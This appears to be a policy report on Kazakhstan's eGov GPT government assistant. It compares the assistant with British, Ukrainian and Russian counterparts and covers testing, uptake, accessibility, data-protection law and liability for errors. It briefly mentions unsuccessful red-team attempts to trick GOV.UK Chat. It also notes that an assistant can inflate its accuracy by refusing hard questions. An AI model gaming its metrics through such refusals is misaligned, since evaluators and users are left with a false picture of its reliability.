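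A test in Kazakh and Russian would be only partly useful to those countries. Many people in Tajikistan speak Russian, so the Russian results would be relevant there, but Tajik is unrelated to Kazakh. Togo would need tests in French and probably Ewe, and Sierra Leone would need them in English and Krio. The Kazakh results could still suggest how well the assistant works in a language with little text. Each country would also have to connect the assistant to its own services and databases and test those connections separately.

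The case for testing is stronger in Kazakhstan, where people already rely on the assistant and the government is putting it in service centers in every region. Officials do not seem to have replied to Ahn's proposal, though his article appeared only on 30 November.

### Assistants in other countries

Several governments are building similar assistants, but they measure them very differently. The table compares eGov GPT with three of them.

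| Assistant | What it does | Published accuracy | Published use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGov GPT, Kazakhstan | Prepares applications for about 50 services | None | About 150,000 uses from April to August |
| GOV.UK Chat, United Kingdom | Answers questions | 90 percent | More than 15,000 questions from late March to mid-May |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Answers questions and completes a few services | None | 3 million people in the app's first month |
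| Robot Max on Gosuslugi, Russia | Answers questions; 50 services by dialogue planned for 2026 | None | None |

### GOV.UK Chat

The British assistant does the least of the four and has the best-documented tests. It uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, to answer questions, but does not submit applications. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the assistant's launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May, it does not try to give advice and tells people not to share personal information.

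The Government Digital Service, which built GOV.UK Chat, ran two public pilots first. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version, and 641 people later asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and they counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the answers they marked inaccurate were partly right.

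That strictness makes it risky to compare the 90 percent with eGov AI's 84 or 86. If the staff in Kazakhstan accepted partly correct answers, eGov AI would have scored lower under the British rules. If they were just as strict, the two assistants may have been fairly close in accuracy.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria for assessing answers. The team checks whether an answer is accurate, follows the official text that the software found, addresses the question, includes all necessary details, stays consistent and avoids inappropriate or misleading content. For routine tests of new versions, the developers use another language model to judge the answers. Experts also read conversations, and a monitoring system flags possible problems in live use for people to review.

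A separate figure for unanswered questions is especially useful because an assistant can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult ones. GOV.UK Chat answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy applies only to those answers, it accurately answers about 79 percent of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79). The slides on eGov AI do not show how the testers counted questions the assistant failed to answer.

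Some of the other British results are less certain than they look. In a survey of app users, 73 percent found the assistant useful and 64 percent were satisfied, but the list of methods shows only 45 survey responses from the app study. The percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, with a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. None of the 508 recorded attempts to trick the assistant into a harmful or inappropriate response during the pilots succeeded, but the true success rate for attempts of the same kind could still be up to about 0.6 percent. A successful trick could do more damage in eGov GPT because it can act on a person's behalf.

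Journalists found a different kind of mistake around the time of the launch. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, The Times asked GOV.UK Chat how a £1,000 rise from an income of £99,000 would affect a person's eligibility for tax-free childcare. The assistant reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. A limit does apply when expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. The person might well have remained eligible, but the assistant did not mention the limit or ask for the details needed to apply it.

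eGov GPT could make the same mistake when it decides which questions to ask. A test that only compared its conclusion with the right one might count such a case as a success. Testers would need scenarios just above and just below each limit, and would have to check that the assistant asked about the condition.

Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context". The article argues that this is the wrong comparison, because a human adviser can ask further questions, look at a person's records or refer them to a specialist. The objection is fair, but some comparison with people is still necessary. Choosing the right service 95 percent of the time is an improvement if consultants in Kazakhstan's service centers manage 90 percent, but a step backward if they manage 99 percent. Ahn's scenarios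 could also be used for this comparison if some testers took them to a consultant or used the ordinary portal.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has also tested general chatbots on public services, comparing answers from models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with official sources. It found many correct answers but large differences in quality, particularly on specialized topics, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Outsiders could test eGov GPT's answers in a similar way without the ministry's help, but they would need that help to test applications made through the assistant, because these would have to be submitted under real identities.

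### Diia.AI

Ukraine's assistant is a closer match because it also delivers services in the chat. It opened in September 2025 on the web portal of Diia, the country's system for digital public services. It explains how to use any service on the portal, and the first one it could complete was an income certificate. According to *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalog of AI policies, the assistant runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the developers trained further on Ukrainian government material. The mobile app got an assistant in May 2026. *Diia.AI on mobile*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, lists its functions as residence certificates for adults and children and the payment of traffic fines.

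That is far fewer services than the 50 that Kazakhstan reports, and most of them are certificates, the easiest type to handle. For a fine, the assistant notifies the driver and provides a payment link. However, the Ukrainian ministry has been clearer about which services the chat can complete.

Ukraine does not seem to have published an accuracy figure for Diia.AI. It opened the assistant to everyone as a beta version and asked users to mark each response as effective or ineffective and explain why. The ministry added spoken requests to the portal in July 2026. ZN.UA's *Дія.АI навчилася розуміти голосові запити користувачів* ("Diia.AI Has Learned to Understand Users' Voice Requests") reports that the ministry again invited the public to test the function and send comments.

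User ratings produce a lot of feedback cheaply and cover questions phrased in ways testers would not think of. But people can only report the errors they notice. Someone who receives clear but wrong instructions may rate them as effective and discover the mistake only weeks later. User ratings are better for finding confusing answers than for estimating how often the assistant is wrong, so Kazakhstan would still need expert graders.

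The published numbers concern use. *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that the developers had expected 150,000 requests a month on the portal and after about three weeks were heading for 300,000. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant but had received only a little over 6,000 certificates through it, or about three for every hundred users. Most users presumably wanted advice or a service the chat could not yet complete, so the ratio does not mean that 97 percent of them failed. As in Kazakhstan, though, use far exceeds completed requests.

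The app's assistant gained users much faster than the portal's. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* reports that, according to the ministry, 3 million people used the app's assistant in the first month to generate records and pay fines. By June, the portal's assistant had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. Some of the difference may come from traffic fines, which drivers can pay after a notification in the chat without describing anything. These payments are useful, but they aren't evidence that the assistant understands requests.

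*A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, says that an AI consultant resolves more than 90 percent of inquiries across more than 165 services. The consultant is a customer support tool separate from Diia.AI, so the figure does not measure Diia.AI's accuracy. The inquiries counted as resolved may also include those from people who gave up without asking for a human operator. An earlier version of the consultant was based on ChatGPT and worked through messaging apps such as Telegram and Viber, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*.

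Ukraine's experience is most useful to Kazakhstan for choosing services. In Diia, 20 services account for 70 percent of all requests, so the developers planned to start with the ten most requested. Kazakhstan plans to reach 70 percent with 150 services. Diia's much smaller catalog explains only part of the difference, because the extra services in Kazakhstan's register include many that few people ever request. The Ukrainian figure makes Konyashkin's claim that ten services account for 80 percent of traffic more believable. It also adds to the suspicion that eGov GPT's first 50 services left out some very busy ones.

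### Gosuslugi

Russia has published the least about its tests. In June 2024 Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development, said his ministry was comparing models from the Russian companies Yandex and Sber for Gosuslugi, the national portal for government services. The test was closed, and he expected to present the results that September, according to www1.ru (2024). The results do not seem to be publicly available.

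The Gosuslugi portal already has an assistant called Robot Max. Samusenko (2026) reports in *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* ("AI Assistants and Agents to Appear on Gosuslugi") that Deputy Minister Sergei Tsvetkov listed the tasks for the year on 30 September 2026. They include offering the 50 most popular services through dialogue, enabling Robot Max to answer questions on more than 500 additional topics, and placing it on 1,200 federal and regional agency websites. It is unclear how many of the 50 services already work this way.

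Shadayev's longer-term plan resembles Madiyev's. In late November he said Gosuslugi could become a universal national AI agent, partly because the state already knows a lot about its users, according to Tatar-inform's *Шадаев допустил превращение «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) ("Shadayev Suggests Gosuslugi Could Become a National AI Agent").

If Russia publishes test results, they could serve as a rough standard for eGov GPT's Russian, since people in both countries use words such as *прописка* for similar procedures. They would help little in judging its Kazakh or its handling of speech that mixes Kazakh and Russian. Results from Britain or Ukraine would not fill that gap either, so Kazakhstan will have to run those tests itself.

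## Who uses the assistant, and where

Madiyev probably reported that people had used eGov GPT more than 150,000 times by 11 August 2026. Abuova, The Times of Central Asia and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website all give that number of uses, but the website's summary of the same session says that more than 150,000 people had used the assistant. The number of people would be well below the number of uses if many people used the assistant more than once.

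The ministry does not seem to have defined a "use". It could be an opened chat, a conversation or a single message, so five messages from one person about one address could count as one use or five.

The Astana Times, in its report on Konyashkin's August presentation, says the assistant delivered more than 20,000 services. One person can receive several services, but many conversations end without any, so this figure is better for estimating uptake than the 150,000 uses, although it dates from an earlier, unspecified day. The 150,000 uses are better treated as an upper limit.

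There seems to be no later count of either kind. In October Madiyev updated the number of services but not the number of uses, and the ministry's November statement on the service centers doesn't give one either.

### An estimate of uptake

Birbayeva counts more than 51 million eGov services in the first ten months of 2026, a baseline of about 5.1 million a month. *Since the beginning of 2025, over 26 million state services* (eGov.kz, 2025) provides an older baseline, covering the portal and the mobile app for the first half of that year. The table compares eGov GPT's figures with four months of services on each baseline, and with four months of all the services the state delivers.

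| Baseline | Services in four months | 150,000 uses as a share | 20,000 delivered services as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGov, January to October 2026 | 20.4 million | 0.7 percent | 0.10 percent |
| eGov, first half of 2025 | 17.3 million | 0.9 percent | 0.12 percent |
| All services delivered, 2025 | 97.5 million | 0.15 percent | 0.02 percent |

Uptake was below 1 percent, and probably closer to one in a thousand eGov services. The unknown launch day makes little difference. On the 2026 baseline, the share of uses is 0.7 percent for a 1 April launch and 0.9 percent for a 30 April launch.

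Most requests are for services that eGov GPT did not yet offer, so a fairer comparison leaves those out. If the first 50 services made up 30 percent of eGov requests, people made about 6 million requests for them in four months. The 150,000 uses of the assistant would then account for at most about 2.5 percent of these requests.

An average over four months can hide fast growth. If people used the assistant 10,000 times in the first month and use doubled every month, the total would be 150,000, but the last month would have 80,000 uses, or 1.6 percent of a month's eGov services. Monthly figures would show whether anything like this happened.

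Use of eGov as a whole was growing quickly before the assistant existed. NITEC's *In the first half of 2024* reports more than 20 million services for that half-year. The total for the same period in 2025 was 26 million. The monthly average rose from about 4.3 million in 2025 to 5.1 million in 2026. This increase of 0.8 million is about twenty times the assistant's monthly average of 37,500 uses, so eGov GPT can account for very little of it.

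eGov GPT should mainly help people who don't know which service they need, and nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are. Someone who orders the same certificate every few months already knows where to find it, and a chat would only slow them down. Even a very good assistant might therefore handle only a modest share of requests, so low uptake in the first months does not mean it has failed.

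### How officials count users

If the 150,000 were all different people, they would equal about 2 percent of the 6.4 million who used eGov Mobile each month at the end of 2025. According to Astana Hub, the ministry expected its 50 planned AI agents to help around 7 million citizens, but eGov GPT is only one part of that plan.

At an undated government meeting described by Astakhov in *«We Need to Check That»*, Madiyev said that more than 600,000 people used domestic AI models and that Aitu, the domestic digital platform, had around 700,000 users, "almost a million". President Tokayev replied that both of the ministry's figures needed checking.

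The government's figures for Aitu vary greatly with the definition of a user. In August 2026 the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website reported 6.8 million users but a monthly audience of just over 1 million. The first figure presumably includes people who registered once and never returned. The same may be true of the 13 million eGov users in the headline of Ak Zhaiyk's *13 миллионов пользователей eGov и несколько АЭС* (2026) ("13 Million eGov Users and Several Nuclear Power Plants"), a report on Tokayev's speech in Moscow in November.

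### The digital service centers

People can also use eGov GPT at terminals in the digital service centers, the first of which opened in Zhezkazgan on 4 June. Self-service takes up 70 percent of the floor. Another 20 percent is an expert zone, where consultants help visitors with the digital services, and the last 10 percent is a digital skills classroom.

The Astana office, modeled on an Apple Store, opened around the start of July, according to Kazpravda.kz's *В столице открылся ЦОН по принципу Apple Store* (2026) ("Service Center Modeled on the Apple Store Opens in the Capital"). Visitors can apply for services on a computer, ask eGov GPT, or request an identity card or passport at a separate terminal. The state corporation's employees guide visitors through the process instead of completing it for them. In Shymkent, visitors sit in front of large screens and the service desks are no longer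 staffed, as Masalyova (2026) reports in *Цифровой ЦОН нового формата открылся в Шымкенте* ("New-Format Digital Service Center Opens in Shymkent").

Offices opened slowly at first and much faster in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Offices open | Regions with an office, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 1 | 1 |
| 3 July | 3 | 3 |
| 11 August | 4 | 3 |
| 6 October | 5 | 4 |
| 18 November | 9 | 8 |
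| Early December | Not stated | 12 |

The November figure comes from the ministry, as reported in Brynyuk (2026), *В Казахстане открываются AI ЦОНы* ("AI Service Centers Are Opening in Kazakhstan"), which lists the nine cities. Two of them, Zhezkazgan and Satpayev, are in the same region, so the nine offices cover eight regions. The December figure appears in Timofeev (2026), *Госуслуги - без проблем* ("Public Services Without Problems"), a report on the opening in Kostanay.

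Bektenov ordered every region to complete the conversion by the end of the year, and about eight still had to do so in the last weeks of December. Some of them may miss the deadline. In October, according to the newspaper Vremya, ten regions were due to finish preparing their premises by the end of the year, but six others still had to find the money and set an opening date.

The order is also ambiguous, because a region can have one converted office and many ordinary centers. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, who heads the state corporation, told reporters in Kostanay that this year's plan covers regional capitals and large cities. The corporation will consider district centers afterwards. If this plan satisfies the order, the government could meet the deadline without converting any rural centers.

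The offices cannot have contributed much to the assistant's early use. The first four had served just over 4,000 people by 11 August, or roughly 20 to 30 people per office a day. If each visitor used eGov GPT once, they would account for less than 3 percent of the 150,000 uses. Nearly all the use must have happened elsewhere, presumably on people's phones.

### The 30 percent fall in visits

When the government discusses the assistant, it often mentions a 30 percent fall at the Public Service Centers, but its statements differ on what fell and when.

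| Source | What fell by 30 percent | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, Madiyev's report | Applications to operators | Not stated |
| Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, summary of the session | Visits | Not stated |
| The Astana Times, on Konyashkin's presentation | Visits | First half of 2026 compared with first half of 2025 |
| Brynyuk, on the ministry's November statement | Requests to operators | "Recent years" |

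Requests to operators can fall even if the number of visitors stays the same. Suppose 100 people visit a center one year, and 40 serve themselves while 60 go to an operator. If 100 people visit the next year and 58 serve themselves, operators see 42 people, 30 percent fewer. The ministry's November statement partly supports this explanation, since it mentions that visitors increasingly get the service without an operator.

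The period matters just as much, because a 30 percent fall is dramatic in one year but would average less than 9 percent a year over four.

The ministry attributes the 30 percent fall mostly to popular services moving online, including cadastral passports for real estate. This is plausible, and a rough estimate suggests that eGov GPT contributed little. Timofeev reports that front offices in Kostanay Region accepted about 176,000 applications in the first half of 2026. If the other 19 regions were similar, the national total was about 3.5 million, and a 30 percent fall to that level would mean about 1.5 million fewer applications. The assistant's 20,000 delivered services would explain little more than 1 percent of that fall, even if each had replaced a visit.

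Self-service had become popular in Kostanay without the new offices. Residents obtained more than 441,000 services on their own in that half-year, 259,000 more than a year earlier. The region's digital office did not open until December, and eGov GPT had existed for less than half of the period.

The fall in visits may not entirely reflect people's preferences. The centers stopped handling work permits for labor migrants on 13 April 2026, and migrants can now apply for them only online, according to eGov.kz's *Portal's news*. A fall in visits is good when people have found a quicker way to get a service, but it can also include people who gave up or had to ask a relative for help.

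### Phones, banking apps and Aitu

People now get nearly two-thirds of eGov services by smartphone. The eGov Mobile app delivered about 45 percent in the first half of 2025, and people who already have the app can try eGov GPT in a few taps.

The government has also placed some services in banking and other mobile apps. Konyashkin said in August that it was looking for the simplest way to reach citizens through systems they already use. The government is adding education, healthcare and social protection services to Aitu as well.

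These routes compete with the assistant. A request made in a banking app can count toward eGov GPT's coverage, but it lowers uptake. There is no sign that eGov GPT works inside the banking apps or Aitu. If the ministry put it there, more people would come across it, but they would need to know they were talking to the state's assistant and not the bank's.

### People who may be left out

Orazaly (2026) argues in a reader's opinion article, *Digital Government Should Not Leave People Behind*, that putting a service online does not automatically make it accessible. He is mainly concerned about older people and some rural residents. Someone may use WhatsApp every day and still not know how to use a digital signature, find the right service or understand what information it requires.

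eGov GPT could help with two of those three difficulties. People can describe their situation in their own words, and the assistant can explain an official term. Being able to speak instead of type should help people who see poorly or find a keyboard difficult. But the assistant cannot give anyone a smartphone, and a person who has trouble with the digital signature may get stuck at the very end, after the chat has gone well.

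The digital offices can help with that. In Kostanay, for example, visitors can get a digital signature on the spot. Someone who has never applied online may need the consultants more than the terminals, and the ministry stresses that every office has consultants. It has not published how many consultants there are or how long people wait to see one. The Times of Central Asia notes that the government has not said how the change will affect staffing. If the government uses the new format to save on staff, the people who most need help will be hurt most.

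Rural residents also face the problem of distance, since the new offices are opening in cities first. Internet access is also uneven. At the meeting Astakhov describes, Madiyev reported plans to connect 1,900 villages to fiber-optic internet, which suggests that many still rely on slower or less stable connections.

The state corporation trained more than 18,000 people from rural communities in digital literacy in 2026, according to Orazaly. More than a third of Kazakhstan's roughly 20 million people live in the countryside, so the training reached about one rural resident in 400. Many of the others don't need it, but Orazaly is probably right that the training should be permanent, not offered only when a new system launches.

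Officials have said very little about people with disabilities. A blind visitor needs a terminal that can read out the whole application, including the summary before confirmation, and a deaf visitor needs everything in text. A wheelchair user needs to be able to reach the screen and, at the Kostanay office, which is on the second floor, needs a working lift. The offices may well have all of this, but the ministry does not seem to have published accessibility requirements for the offices or eGov GPT. The state corporation's home visits are a useful alternative for people who cannot travel, but they don't make the assistant easier to use.

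Some people depend on cash as well as personal help. In June, Britanova (2026) reported in *У казахстанцев возникли проблемы с оплатой в ЦОНах* ("Kazakhstanis Have Trouble Paying at Service Centers") that it was becoming impossible to pay state fees for the centers' services at the cash desks of Kazpost, the national postal company. An older person may complete an application with a consultant's help but be unable to pay the fee without a bank card.

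Orazaly proposes that every major digital service keep a simple alternative for people who cannot use it alone, and that the government measure whether people use services successfully. The two proposals belong together because when a consultant completes an application for a visitor at a terminal, the statistics may record it as self-service, which would make the alternative look unnecessary. The ministry could avoid this by counting assisted requests separately and publishing completion rates by age and district.

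For now, the ordinary centers in rural districts still have counters. They lack the new terminals, but visitors can hand an application to an operator, which is no longer possible in the new Shymkent office.

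## Personal data, errors and legal responsibility

Three Kazakh laws cover most of what can go wrong with eGov GPT, although none names it. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets duties for the owners and users of AI systems. The *Digital Code* (2026) covers digital identity, signatures, and the state's platforms and records. *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013) limits how anyone may collect, store and share information about people. All three are new or have recently changed, so there can be little case law on the parts that matter most for the assistant.

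| Law | Signed | In force | Most relevant parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | Informing users, managing risks |
| Personal data law, first amendments | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | Automated processing, objections |
| Digital Code | 9 January 2026 | About 12 July 2026 | Signatures, logs, review of automated decisions |
| Personal data law, further amendments | 24 June 2026 | Mostly 25 August 2026 | Register of breaches, stricter protection |

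PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) gives the starting date of the AI law, and Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026) gives the dates of the June amendments. The Digital Code took effect six months after its publication, probably around 12 July. EY's *New Rules on Third-Party Access to Digital Records* (2026) gives that date for the entry into force of an order implementing the Code. eGov GPT had been running since April, so someone with a complaint about a request from May may not be able to rely on the Code.

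### Informing users and managing risks

Article 21 of the AI law requires that users know when a service involves AI, and the assistant's name makes this clear enough. Article 7 goes further and entitles users to complete information about a system's characteristics and limitations. For eGov GPT, this should include at least a list of the services it offers, which the ministry does not seem to have published. It is debatable whether Article 7 also covers error rates, but a Kazakh speaker choosing between the chat and the ordinary portal would surely want to know them.

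Under Article 16, people may also refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires them to. This right is only useful if they have another way to apply. Nobody staffs the service desks in the new Shymkent office, so a visitor who refuses would have to use the portal or go to a different center.

Article 18 requires the owner to identify a system's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and update the assessment at least once a year. The owner does not have to publish the assessment.

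The law sorts AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk, and each system's owner chooses its class. No official account of eGov GPT mentions its class. Medium risk seems the best fit, because it covers systems whose disruption can make users less efficient and cause material damage. The case for high risk would be stronger if the state closed more service counters and many people had no other way to apply.

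The AI law defines its three risk classes by what happens when a system breaks down or stops, at least in the unofficial English translation. This is an odd test for eGov GPT. Most people could use the portal if the assistant went offline for a day, but it could also send thousands of people to the wrong service while still running. The duties to inform users and manage risks apply to all three classes, so a system's class matters less than it might seem. Even a high-risk system needs an audit under the law only if its owner wants it on a government list of trusted systems.

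### A wrong address on a school application

Suppose a mother moves and, before registering her new address, asks eGov GPT to enroll her son in first grade. The assistant uses her old address, and she approves the draft application with a face scan. By the time she notices the error, the school near her new home is full.

| Who might be responsible | Why | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| The mother | She approved the application | The app did not show the address clearly |
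| The ministry, probably the owner | Owners answer for the results of their AI systems | She confirmed the draft |
| The technical operator | It maintains the systems | Nothing broke down |
| The body that keeps the address register | It must ensure the quality of its data | She had not yet registered the move |
| The school | It made the decision | It applied the rules to the application it received |

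A user's own approval is the main obstacle to contesting an error. Under Article 46 of the Digital Code, proving one's identity online counts as validly expressing the wish to receive a service, and under Article 49 a digital signature has the same force as a handwritten one. Article 50 gives signers some protection by requiring the signing software to let them review the document, wait for their explicit confirmation and let them save a copy.

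Article 47 of the Code treats a face scan or a one-time code as a weaker form of confirmation than a signature. This form does not guarantee that the content stays unchanged, and the Code does not require the content to be shown first, as it does for a signature. If eGov GPT accepts biometrics, as in Mun's example of the school transfer, the easiest way to approve an application also offers the least protection, unless the state's technical requirements add the missing safeguards.

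The ministry is responsible for the assistant's errors, but this responsibility is hard to enforce. Article 21 of the AI law makes owners responsible for ensuring that their systems' results, which include information as well as decisions and actions, comply with the law. Article 8 divides responsibility among everyone involved according to their role, but doesn't define the shares. Article 24 refers to the Civil Code for compensation. The Digital Code adds that owners are liable for harm from their unlawful acts or failures to act, but copying an outdated address is not obviously unlawful. The mother would have a better case if she could show that the ministry knew the assistant often used old addresses and did nothing about it.

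The operator, probably the state company National Information Technologies, would be the natural target of a claim if the application had been lost before it reached the school. The school has a good defense, because Article 64 of the Code requires bodies with access to the national registers to get information from them instead of asking people for documents.

Each of the five can therefore blame another, and the boy may still have no place at the nearer school. Neither the AI law nor the Digital Code gives people extra time when an assistant's mistake makes them miss a deadline. The government could fix this by letting a corrected application keep the date of the first request.

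People can be worse off if the assistant picks the wrong service or wrongly tells them that they do not qualify, and they never apply. In that case, no official has made a decision that they could appeal. The AI law treats such advice as a result for which the owner is responsible, but the person would have to prove what the assistant wrote.

### Complaints and evidence

The mother would normally start with the school or the local education department, which can correct the application and may still find a place. If they refuse, Kazakhstan's *Administrative Procedural and Process-Related Code* (2020) governs complaints against state bodies and any court case that follows.

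Article 19-1 of the personal data law gives people a faster way to object to automated processing. The organization that holds the data must explain the procedure, consider an objection within three working days and report the result, and the person can then appeal. However, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which introduced the article, defines automated processing as processing in which the holder takes no part. If a school employee rejected the application, the faster procedure probably does not apply. The definition may have changed since then, because Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) lists automated processing among the terms that the June amendments redefined, with effect from August.

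The applicant needs records to prove her case. Article 77 of the Digital Code requires state systems that request a citizen's data to record this in the citizen's eGov account, so she should be able to see that a system retrieved her address. The record need not include the conversation, which would show whether the assistant asked if she still lived there. Users may ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights and for the data behind a decision, but under Article 16 of the AI law the user agreement helps determine how much they receive. The ministry, which presumably writes that agreement, could avoid many disputes by attaching the chat to each application so that both the applicant and the deciding body can read it.

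People can also take complaints about the handling of personal data to the data protection authority, which, according to Morgan Lewis, is currently the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The ministry would then be judging complaints about its own assistant. It may do so fairly, and people can still go to court, but an independent authority's decisions would be more convincing.

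Enforcement was weak even before the assistant existed. Dubovitskaya (2025), a legal scholar at Toraighyrov University, reviewed court practice on personal data and called it undeveloped and unsystematic. She blamed unclear criteria for lawful processing, weak rules on consent and low public awareness. The January amendments address some of these problems. Consent can now last only as long as its purpose requires, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. When someone withdraws consent, the holder has fifteen working days to stop processing the data or justify a refusal.

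### What the assistant may read and keep

The National AI Platform is linked to more than 120 state databases, but those links probably don't show what eGov GPT can read. Article 17 of the personal data law requires the platform's operator or the data's holder to remove identifying details from personal data before the platform uses them. Developers can train a model on anonymous records, but an assistant can't use them to fill in someone's address. eGov GPT must therefore get personal records another way, presumably through the e-government gateway.

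The law is not entirely clear on when the assistant needs consent to use personal records. Under the personal data law, people normally give consent through a state service that also notifies them when someone views or changes their data. Article 82 of the Digital Code lets the state use records on its platform to provide public services without the consent of the data's owners, but only in compliance with the personal data law. Consent is clear when a person asks for a service and approves the use of their records, but not when the assistant also looks up relatives, such as a child's other parent, who have not asked for anything.

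The assistant should read only the data it needs, because the law prohibits processing more than the purpose requires. The holder may keep the data until it has achieved that purpose, unless other legislation sets a different period. For an application, that might be until the service is complete and any appeal is over. Conversations are more sensitive than forms because people may mention an illness, a divorce or a debt that no form would ask about. Officials do not seem to have said how long eGov GPT keeps conversations. People can ask for deletion under Article 41 of the Digital Code, but the state can refuse if it needs the data to provide public services.

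The same rules limit the use of chats to improve the language models. Asking for a school place does not mean agreeing to this use, so the ministry would probably need to get consent or anonymize the text. Removing names may not be enough, because a message about a rare disease in a small village can still identify its author.

Stricter security rules took effect on 12 July. They require encrypted storage, logs of operations on restricted data, and biometric login for databases with more than 100,000 restricted records, according to Baker McKenzie. The June amendments also place anyone who holds data on 500,000 or more people in the strictest class, and eGov Mobile alone has many times that number of users. Holders in that class must notify the data protection authority when they start or stop processing. That authority is the ministry, which may also be the holder in this case.

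### AI models hosted abroad

None of the three laws seems to contain a general ban on officials using AI models hosted abroad. Any such ban probably comes from a separate order, and no text of one seems to be public. The AI law has much the same effect for sensitive data, because Article 17 allows only a "local" system to process data to which the law restricts access. Such a system must train and run on its owner's infrastructure, without a connection to public networks. An official who pasted a family's medical records into ChatGPT would break this rule.

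The rule applies to the data regardless of who types it, so it should also cover restricted information in citizens' chats with eGov GPT. If the assistant runs on Alem.Cloud, it comes much closer to meeting the rule than a foreign service would, but people still reach it over the internet, a public network. The ministry presumably isolates the language model from the app that people use, but the law is unclear on whether that is enough.

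The version inside ChatGPT is harder to classify. It seems only to answer questions, and there is no sign that it can read state databases. But a user could type an identification number or a diagnosis into it, and the message would go to OpenAI, an American company. The personal data law requires holders of personal data to store it in Kazakhstan. It allows transfers to countries that protect such data, and to others in certain cases, such as when the person consents. The Russian edition of the law lists an official letter with a title to the effect that the database in Kazakhstan must be kept current as data is added to one abroad. That suggests a foreign copy is acceptable if there is also a local one.

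The law does not apply to people who handle data purely for personal or family needs, so a mother who asks ChatGPT about her son's enrollment does not break it. It is less clear whether the ministry or OpenAI would count as the holder of what she types. A warning not to enter personal information, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, would reduce the risk whoever is responsible.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

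People have reason to worry about giving the state's systems more data. In 2025 the names, identification numbers and other personal data of 16 million people, about four-fifths of the population, became openly available. Jas Alash's *16 млн қазақстандықтың дерегі тараған іс* ("The Case of the Leaked Data of 16 Million Kazakhstanis") (2026) reported in October that the ministry did not know how the investigation had ended.

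In June 2026 a database of the same size turned up at a debt collection agency in the Zhetysu region, and police detained suspects, according to Ak Zhaiyk's *Данные 16 миллионов казахстанцев нашли у коллекторов* ("Data on 16 Million Kazakhstanis Found at Debt Collectors"). It may have been the same data, but the matching size is weak evidence of that.

In August a seller offered data on 15 million citizens and claimed to have taken it from eGov. Radio Azattyk's *Хакеры заявили об утечке данных 15 млн казахстанцев* ("Hackers Claim Leak of Data on 15 Million Kazakhstanis") explains that the news came from Mash, a Telegram channel with links to Russia's security services. On 12 August, the day after Madiyev presented the figures for eGov GPT, Argumenty i Fakty reported that the authorities had not confirmed a breach or a leak. The seller could have passed off older data as a fresh copy from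 eGov to get a better price, but this is only a guess, and the lack of confirmation does not rule out a breach.

Many leaks happen without hackers. *Не только из-за хакеров* ("Not Only Because of Hackers") (Gani, 2026) describes inspections that found employees sharing passwords, collecting data "just in case" and having access to databases they did not need. Prosecutors registered 90 criminal offenses involving personal data in the first seven months of 2026, down from 172 a year earlier. The drop could mean that fewer offenses occurred or that fewer were discovered.

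If eGov GPT can read only the records of the person who has logged in, it gives careless employees access to little they could not already see. Stored conversations, however, would be a new collection of private information, and someone with a borrowed password might be able to read them.

The government has responded with new rules and some prosecutions. In March Madiyev presented measures to carry out the new Constitution's protection of personal data (Usmanova, 2026, *Kazakhstan plans to strengthen protection of citizens' personal data*). The June amendments created a state register of breaches. According to a legal review on Astana Hub, cybersecurity bodies will supply the entries whether or not the organization concerned agrees, so leaks will be harder to hide. Under the Digital Code, once the data protection authority has informed an operator of a breach, the operator must notify the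 people affected through their eGov accounts or by text message.

By the end of September, police had three criminal cases under way over the spread of personal data and had arrested three people, according to Belousova's *Утечки данных в Казахстане* ("Data Leaks in Kazakhstan", 2026). It is unclear whether these cases concern any of the large leaks.

### AI in benefit and disability cases

eGov GPT helps people apply for a service, while other AI systems already help to determine what they are entitled to. By August the state had used AI in 99,000 assessments of living conditions for targeted social assistance and in 151,000 cases of establishing disability, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website. If the AI were wrong in 1 percent of these cases and nobody corrected it, there would be 2,500 wrong results. The official account does not give an actual error rate.

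It doesn't describe a human check either. Under the social assistance plan, which was due to start in October, the local government body makes the final decision on the AI's draft. No such description seems to be public for disability. Specialists presumably still decide, but it is unclear whether they examine each case themselves or mainly confirm what the software proposes.

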